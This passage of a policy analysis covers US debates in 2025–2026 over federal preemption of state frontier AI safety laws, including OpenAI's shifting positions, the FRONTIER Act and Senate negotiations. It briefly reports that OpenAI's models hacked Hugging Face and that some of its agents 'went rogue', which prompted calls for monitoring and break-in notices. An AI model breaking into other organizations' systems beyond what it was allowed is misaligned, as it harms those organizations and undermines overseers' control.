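OpenAI spent the summer asking states to pass similar laws. On July 15, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could create "a de facto national standard" if they kept to safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep", where additions make state laws diverge, and "mission creep", where states take on national security decisions or "highly technical reviews". He called for a "single national frontier safety regime" and praised many provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would preempt state laws, though he did not use the word "preemption".

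OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face that same month. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 21, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organization's security. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. "Harmonization does not mean freezing safety requirements in place," the company wrote in its post, which Willing (2026) quotes in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*.

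This request is in tension with the June blueprint. If Congress had already preempted state laws on frontier safety risks, California probably could not have added the monitoring rule that OpenAI now wanted. OpenAI would have had to ask Congress, which had not passed a frontier safety law. OpenAI's experience therefore supports Mowshowitz's concern about broad preemption.

On September 9, OpenAI called for binding federal rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before it adjourned. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a major push that followed incidents in which some of OpenAI's own agents "went rogue". Lehane wanted developers to monitor their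 models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that violates human intent or established boundaries, and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". Lehane also wanted them to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose protected systems their models broke into during development or testing.

OpenAI still wanted preemption, although Lehane again avoided the word. He presented the June blueprint, which asks for preemption, as the path to a federal law and wrote that Congress could "codify" the common state safeguards. Until then, he wanted states to keep legislating. He endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them.

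OpenAI's position on blocking releases changed only partly. Lehane wanted governments to set shared safety bars for "when and how development should slow or stop", and in August he had told the Guardian that a national law should include a pause mechanism, as The Next Web reported. Both ideas go beyond the evaluations and recommendations in the blueprint. But Lehane did not propose giving CAISI or any other agency the power to block a model, and he did not withdraw the blueprint's statement that CAISI should not have it.

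News coverage made the September proposal look stricter than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. Lehane described this gate as a step that OpenAI itself had introduced before wider internal use of its model Astra. The proposal for mandatory federal evaluation before public release comes from the blueprint.

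### What survived from the 2025 offer

| Version | What developers would give | What they would get | Who would grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 offer | Voluntary access for federal testing | Preemption of state frontier security rules and other liability protections | Congress |
| August 2025 letter | A signature on the EU code or a federal agreement | Treatment as compliant with state law | California |
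| SB 3444, which OpenAI backed | A safety protocol, with an EU commitment or a federal testing agreement as one way to qualify | A shield from liability for critical harms | Illinois |
| June 2026 blueprint | Mandatory evaluations, audits, disclosure and incident reports | Preemption of state laws on the same risks | Congress |
| September 2026 call | The blueprint's duties, plus monitoring and notice of break-ins | No new request, but the blueprint's preemption still stood | Congress |

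OpenAI still wanted the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models, with CAISI at the center, and a federal law to displace state rules on frontier safety. Developers would still make the final decision on release. But OpenAI no longer proposed that a company could earn relief just by volunteering. Under the blueprint, testing would be one of several legal duties, and the relief would not depend on a private agreement with CAISI.

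There is good evidence that OpenAI really changed its mind. It accepted mandatory audits and evaluations that it had not offered in 2025, and it asked California for new duties without making them conditional on relief. Those duties could be costly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lehane also gave a plausible reason, writing that OpenAI had reconsidered some California bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

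The more skeptical reading is that OpenAI found a better way to present its request for preemption. It backed the Illinois liability shield only months before it rejected blanket safe harbors. The Next Web pointed out that well-resourced frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's September list, so the rules would burden smaller competitors more. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the SB 53 amendments might protect OpenAI from competition, but that they might also be necessary for safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backs a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. This is weaker evidence about the company, since the money is his own and OpenAI was supporting state bills at the same time.

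Each reading explains a different part of the record. OpenAI became much more willing to accept binding duties, but it kept asking for federal law to displace state law. Its response to a bill that imposed the blueprint's duties and let states demand more would show which reading is more accurate. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if it was not exactly what the company would have designed. He did not say whether that included a bill without preemption.

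## Binding federal duties in place of state laws

Some people take a position between OpenAI's original offer and outright opposition to preemption. They would let federal law displace state frontier AI laws only if Congress enacted comparably strong duties that officials could enforce. Every frontier developer would then have federal obligations, whether or not it volunteered for testing.

Anthropic took roughly this position in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a June essay for the New York Times. He proposed instead a national transparency standard that could supersede state laws once Congress had adopted it. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while saying it would prefer a federal approach.

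### The case for federal duties

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes a detailed case for this kind of exchange in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Bullock begins with rulemaking, in which an agency turns a short statute into detailed regulations and updates them later. Federal agencies have done this for decades in complex industries, and Bullock thinks no state agency can match them.

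Illinois's new audit requirement illustrates the problem. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law gives no state agency explicit power to define them. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing their clients as little trouble as possible, with only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit to deter them from approving clients without proper scrutiny. A federal agency could license auditors, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of those who broke them.

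California's transparency law has a similar weakness. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with it by publishing a "barebones" frontier safety framework that describes its practices in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. A federal regulator with the power to set minimum standards could reject such a framework.

Congress can also regulate a developer anywhere in the country. New York's financial regulator has some rulemaking power under the RAISE Act, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate software companies in California very closely, for practical and constitutional reasons.

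The national security argument is about more than access to classified knowledge. Bullock thinks that AI may soon require serious government intervention, that only the federal government could carry it out, and that the necessary expertise takes years to build. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials improvised it from powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Bullock expects more interventions of this kind if there is no statute.

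All this depends on federal officials using their powers. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns and might not make the work a priority, but argues that the law would still be worth having because a later administration, or the same one after a scare, could use it. This is a good argument for creating federal powers but a weaker one for preemption, since a neglected federal law would leave the public worse off if state laws had already lost their force.

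### What the Great American AI Act would require

The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan was the first detailed attempt at such a trade. Bullock describes it as a real compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal duties, and Trahan, who had favored more oversight, accepted broad preemption.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI could also collect fees from auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. Bullock adds that CAISI would move out of NIST and take on a partly regulatory role.

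A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework. The framework would cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. Any frontier developer releasing a new model would also have to publish a report on the model's intended uses, its risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Developers could redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

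Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, and state attorneys general could also ask to receive the reports.

Each large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough, since a company can faithfully follow a weak one. The IVO would report to CAISI and could refer violations to the US attorney general or to state attorneys general who had opted in.

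Violations of the transparency and reporting rules could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, a severe penalty for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold but a much lighter one for the largest developers. State attorneys general could also seek injunctions, so states would still have a role in enforcement but could no longer write their own rules.

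In exchange, states would lose their power over model development for three years. General laws, deployment rules, and common-law claims such as negligence would remain in force.

Other parts of the draft are voluntary. CAISI would write guidelines, best practices and standards for AI security, but developers would not have to follow them. The Energy Department and NIST would run testbeds where national laboratories and companies could evaluate AI systems together. CAISI would also evaluate models, but the summary lists no duty for developers to submit them. The draft would make disclosure and private audits compulsory while leaving government testing largely unchanged. Relief from state law would not depend on a testing agreement, which is the clearest difference from OpenAI's 2025 offer.

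### How far the preemption would reach

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks enacting it as written would do more harm than good because one clause displaces any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

The draft defines development broadly to include choosing training objectives, training or modifying a model, and deciding before release whether the model meets safety thresholds. A few commentators thought the clause would affect only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would agree, but nobody can be sure because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating".

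Courts have interpreted comparable clauses in other statutes. Some federal laws displace any state law "relating to" a subject, which is very broad. Others displace only a law that "expressly regulates" it, so courts mainly look at what the state law names. Bullock places "specifically regulating" between the two and expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice.

In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for example, the Supreme Court considered a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The state argued, in effect, that it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, any state could avoid preemption by rewriting its slaughterhouse rules as rules about selling meat.

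The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot law that a company can obey only by retraining its model, so Bullock is unsure whether child safety laws such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act would survive.

Bullock considers several other laws almost certain to fall:

- Texas's AI law, which among other things prohibits developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material;
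- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, the milder replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias;
- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the clause could displace several state laws governing developers, including the three frontier laws. That breadth makes the exchange uneven, because the draft contains serious rules on catastrophic risk but no child safety rules to replace the ones it might remove. Bullock thinks this is bad policy and also a political mistake, because child safety laws have powerful supporters who would otherwise have little reason to oppose a frontier safety bill.

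Bullock is even more concerned about losing future state laws. States wrote their frontier statutes as a foundation, and they could pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. The draft would block those laws during a period when AI may change a great deal. Its three-year limit guards against a permanent freeze, but Congress could extend the preemption, and Bullock worries that an inadequate 2026 framework might stay in place indefinitely.

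### One-to-one preemption

Bullock would support what he calls "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would displace state laws on a subject only where it had enacted a strong federal law on that subject. For instance, a federal audit regime would replace state audits of catastrophic risk but would not affect a state law on chatbots for children. Bullock predicts that most of the AI safety community, and other opponents such as child safety advocates, would support such a bill or at least stop opposing it.

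Federal duties could cover the same subjects as state laws and still be too weak to replace them. Bullock found a serious gap in the draft's audit provisions. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear whether the developer would have to do anything if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. CAISI might close the gap by regulation, but courts have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language.

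Bullock also criticized the whistleblower section. It would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, as state laws, including California's, already do, but not someone who warned the government about a serious danger when no law had been broken.

The sponsors were open to changes. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both the audit and whistleblower provisions, according to Bullock. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan also told reporters Congress had an "urgent need" to act on frontier AI and that she hoped it would do so in 2026.

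### The sponsors' revised bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill comes much closer to one-to-one preemption.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
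| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | IVO for large developers | Annual compliance audit for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones |
| Federal power to stop a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |

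The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of laws the preemption clause targets. General laws, laws protecting minors and rules on the use of AI would survive. The summary describes no whistleblower section and does not list whistleblower rules among the subjects states could no longer regulate, so state protections would probably remain. The sponsors avoided the problem Bullock had identified more than they solved it, but at least the bill does not appear to remove state protections without replacing them.

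Public Knowledge now backs the bill because of this change. Trahan said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption had resolved the group's main concern.

According to the summary, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. "New" could mean only obligations enacted in the future, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The second reading fits better because the sponsors named three existing laws as targets.

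The federal duties match or exceed the state ones in several respects. The 72-hour reporting deadline equals New York's and Illinois's and is much shorter than California's. The lower tier of "large" developers covers companies that have at least $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. Developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period would face continuous assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months.

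The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also sets out what would follow a bad assessment. Suppose an IVO told one of these very large developers on March 1 that its safeguards against biological misuse were inadequate. The company would have until March 15 to describe what it had done or intended to do about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether that was enough, and by March 31 the company would have to report the outcome to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

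A developer that missed one of its steps could be penalized up to $1 million a day, but the penalty clause does not list refusing to fix the safeguards as a violation. Bullock's gap is narrower than it was in June, and officials and the public would at least learn of the refusal. But the most important step, making the company act, would still depend largely on the rules the bill requires the Under Secretary to write on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

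The government would have a stronger power in an emergency. An IVO that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days after a written finding. Renewing the 90-day order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

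This procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have deadlines and judicial review, and would replace improvised measures like the Fable order, at least when officials relied on that ground.

Much would depend on judgment in cases between a bad assessment and an emergency. The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that seemed likely to speed up drug discovery could pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. Auditors would have to weigh benefits against risk without an agreed way to measure either.

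Licensed IVOs would also face little liability. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue one only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock had identified the threat of liability as the one thing discouraging rubber-stamp audits in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would mostly remove that threat for IVOs and rely on licensing instead, so a lax licensing office would do more damage than under ordinary liability.

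If preemption took effect immediately, it could also leave a gap before the federal duties began. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so they might spend months with neither a state nor a federal duty to publish one. The IVO requirement would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO with capacity to take on a client, so an administration that was slow to license IVOs could delay the strongest duty. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement applied.

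The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

### The Senate talks

The House bill relied on private auditors, but senators discussed stronger government powers. The main negotiators were two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described their proposal on September 11, based on interviews with Senate aides and others familiar with the talks.

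The proposal would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This goes further than a transparency law, because a company that honestly disclosed poor safeguards might satisfy that law but still breach a duty of care. Senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

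The government could have blocked the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged its decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how far this power would extend.

The Senate approach would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act instead defines preemption by the kind of duty involved. If a state banned the release of models that gave substantial help with biological weapons, the Senate approach would probably displace the ban because of the risk it addressed. The House bill might leave the ban in place, since it is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. The Senate's federal duties might have been stronger, but its preemption could also have taken more power from states over the gravest risks.

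The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests, which Stan identified as the central fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with "government experts to verify and test models". Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

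National laboratories have long experience with weapons and classified research. CAISI has closer ties to AI developers and more experience with their models, but its capacity is limited. Private auditors could inspect a company's internal practices continuously, but they would depend on that company for their fees. A law could use all three, with laboratories testing for weapons risks and auditors checking whether the company followed its own rules.

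An agreement briefly seemed close. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described renewed disagreement over how far the legislation should go. Compromise was harder because the House had only one week in session before the November 3 election and the Senate had about three.

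The talks had stopped by September 29. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

### What a Democratic Congress would change

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had gone to two House committees and was pending before Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Senate proposal existed mainly as terms reported in the press.

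If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the session ends in early January, the bill will expire, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, but that may not help their bill. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably build on their own party's framework instead. The House Democrats' AI commission had already dismissed the June draft as unequal to "the enormity of the moment", and more than 200 state legislators from both parties had asked Congress to remove the draft's preemption of state laws.

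Cruz will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is in line to lead it. In October she released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, and on the same day a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The House bill runs counter to the liability protections OpenAI sought in 2025.

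Democrats will therefore be able to demand more in return for preemption, including mandatory tests by government scientists, or to leave preemption out. They will not be able to legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Republicans who want preemption would therefore still have bargaining power.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Delay may also give developers less reason to accept heavy new duties in exchange for relief from state laws. New York's law takes effect on January 1, so developers will have to set up systems to comply with it while Congress negotiates. After that, federal rules that merely copy the state laws will save them less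 money.

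## Positions that reject the exchange

Trading federal testing for relief from state law has critics on opposite sides. President Trump and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override state AI laws without asking developers for testing in return. Many state officials, unions, consumer groups and safety organizations want to keep those laws no matter how much testing the federal government does.

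### The case for preemption without testing

In an executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that state-by-state rules create a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups. He also objected that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

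The argument about borders resembles Oliver Roberts's objection to California's influence. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rules can affect users everywhere. The White House later called AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon", according to the law firm Proskauer. If states should not regulate AI development, developers should not have to volunteer for tests to be exempt from state rules.

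The argument about cost is also an argument against making relief conditional on testing. Federal evaluators have little reason to examine a 20-person start-up's model. If only tested companies got relief, the start-up would still have to follow every state's rules while its largest competitors would not.

Some supporters of preemption also distrust government safety checks. In the order, Trump took credit for revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump called it "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the audits and data sharing in the draft Great American AI Act could put trade secrets at risk. Hedger was mainly criticizing private audits, but a company could have the same worry about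 showing officials an unreleased model. Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws altogether in September 2026, saying "we don't need it" and pointing to existing law (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

The usual reply is that a national market justifies having Congress write the rules, but doesn't justify having no rules. Blanche's appeal to existing law partly answers this, but laws against fraud and negligence mostly apply after someone has been harmed, whereas the frontier laws make developers plan for catastrophes in advance.

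The administration's conduct has also weakened the case against testing. It kept CAISI, and in June 2026 it set up a voluntary program for early access to frontier models. It now supports both testing and preemption but does not make either a condition of the other.

### From the moratorium to the White House framework

The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 was the clearest attempt at unconditional preemption. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort, argued that state regulation would impede market growth (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure, but opposition to the idea was smaller than that vote suggests, because Cruz was among the 99.

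That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the proposal for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Trump backed it on social media, warning that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called it "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the proposal had nothing to do with defense. After Congress left it out of the bill, Trump turned to his administration's powers.

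The December order gave federal officials several jobs:

- The attorney general would create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Commerce would also make states on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them.
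- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.

The frontier safety laws make developers publish and report information but do not make a model alter its answers, so the FTC's task has little to do with them. Trump also told Commerce to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosure, and the FCC's standard could displace state reporting duties. Those are the parts of the order most likely to affect California's SB 53. Whether the president or an agency has the power to displace a state law in this way is a separate legal dispute.

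The grant provision would also set up a bargain, but with states instead of developers. A state could take federal money in return for promising not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted. Developers would get relief during that period without sharing a model, publishing a report or giving up anything else.

On March 20, 2026, the White House followed the order with a legislative framework, which Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described as a four-page list of priorities. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens", including laws on AI development. States could still protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, make zoning decisions and set rules for their own use of AI.

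The framework would also limit states' power to penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. If a scammer used a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the state could prosecute the scammer but might not be able to fine the developer. Proskauer found it unclear how far this protection would extend, because states would keep their general powers to protect the public. According to the firm's summary, none of the relief depends on testing. The White House wanted a law by the end of 2026, but Congress had not passed one by early December.

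### What the executive order has produced

The attorney general set up the task force on January 9, 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). By December the Justice Department was known to have intervened or filed a brief against two state AI laws, neither of which was a frontier safety law.

The first was a Colorado law that required companies to disclose information about software used for decisions such as mortgage lending, college admissions and hiring, and to prevent the software from discriminating. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to advance diversity or redress past discrimination. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said such laws made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology",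 according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Officials did not use the case to test Trump's argument about state borders. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the Justice Department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states, nor did its press statement mention the task force. Colorado later replaced the law with a milder one. Proskauer pointed out that efforts to amend the law were already under way when xAI sued, so it is hard to know how much the federal intervention contributed. In July the administration issued a proposal against state AI laws that still named the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

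The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on August 1. The Justice Department then filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a lawsuit without joining it. The department cited Trump's order and argued that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts was too broad because it could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

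The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). The order itself exempts child safety laws only from the preemption that Trump's advisers were to propose to Congress, and it does not rule out lawsuits against either kind of law.

In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but its job is to coordinate enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

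The funding threat had produced even less. Commerce's list of state laws, its broadband rules and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, but Axios reported in late April that the agencies had announced none of them. The FCC's 90-day period does not begin until Commerce publishes the list, so the delay also held up the disclosure standard.

The broadband money is still a large potential threat. About $21 billion of the $42.45 billion program remained in September, and future guidance has to identify the states whose AI laws disqualify them from receiving any of it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). Officials decided to spend part of the remainder on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and said they would address other uses once they had a better idea of the cost.

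Under the published schedule, refining the list of locations, taking bids and approving plans could last until about June 2027. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) gives one outside estimate of the cost, $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave at least $11 billion. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that on September 30 states were still waiting to learn how they could use all the money.

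A threat can influence legislators even if it is never carried out. Axios reported that White House officials intervened in Republican-led states to change AI bills they disliked. Proskauer thought the March framework might persuade some legislatures to wait for Congress. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois passed its frontier law almost unanimously, and its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent" in a story ABC News carried.

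### The case for keeping state laws

Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the Great American AI Act draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

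Many of these opponents want federal regulation too. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI immediately while preserving the states' ability to oversee the industry. Ellison, one of the 26, said the legislation must not preempt state rules and should let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

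Opponents' most familiar argument is that states acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades. The 200-plus state legislators who wrote to Congress in June made the same point about social media, where they thought a lack of regulation had left families vulnerable. The record on frontier AI supports the argument, since by December 2026 three states had passed safety laws and Congress had passed none.

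That is a good reason not to preempt state laws before Congress has written its own, but a weaker reason to reject a federal law as strong as the state laws it replaces. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He wants states to keep leading on AI, but this test would allow some preemption.

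The legislators also overstated their case. They wrote that the June draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. The draft did contain federal duties on catastrophic risk. Their complaint was fairer for their other examples, such as state laws against models that discriminate against workers or homebuyers.

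Another argument is that states can correct their mistakes. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, told a press conference that people must be able "to respond in real time" to AI. Colorado replaced its broad law before Congress had passed any comparable one, and OpenAI could ask California to strengthen SB 53 within weeks of a security incident.

But a state's mistakes also affect people in other states until it corrects them, and a legislature may not be the fastest body to make corrections. As Bullock argued, a federal agency with rulemaking power could revise a technical requirement without a new statute, although no federal agency yet has that power over frontier safety.

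The argument most relevant to OpenAI's original offer is about enforcement. Under a voluntary testing agreement, a developer can stop participating, and people outside the government and the company have no right to see the results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. Replacing the statute with the agreement would therefore remove a duty that officials can enforce in court.

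This protection depends on state officials, because a California resident cannot sue to collect the penalty. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the federal draft that without staff to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", which is also true of a state law.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The suits are evidence that states are willing to enforce the law against AI companies. They do not show that a state needs a special frontier statute to do so, because the attorneys general sued under general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which the main bills in Congress would leave in force.

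### Whether the state laws conflict

Trump's order contrasts one national standard with "50 discordant State ones". State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and had enacted hundreds in earlier years, according to Quinlan. A company that sells chatbots, hiring software and image generators nationwide has to follow many different rules. But a law on political deepfakes and a law on hiring software do not conflict just because different states passed them.

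The three frontier safety laws are a much smaller group, and Illinois legislators borrowed from the California and New York laws, as ABC News reported. The main differences are California's longer deadline for incident reports, Illinois's audit requirement and the New York regulator's power to write further rules.

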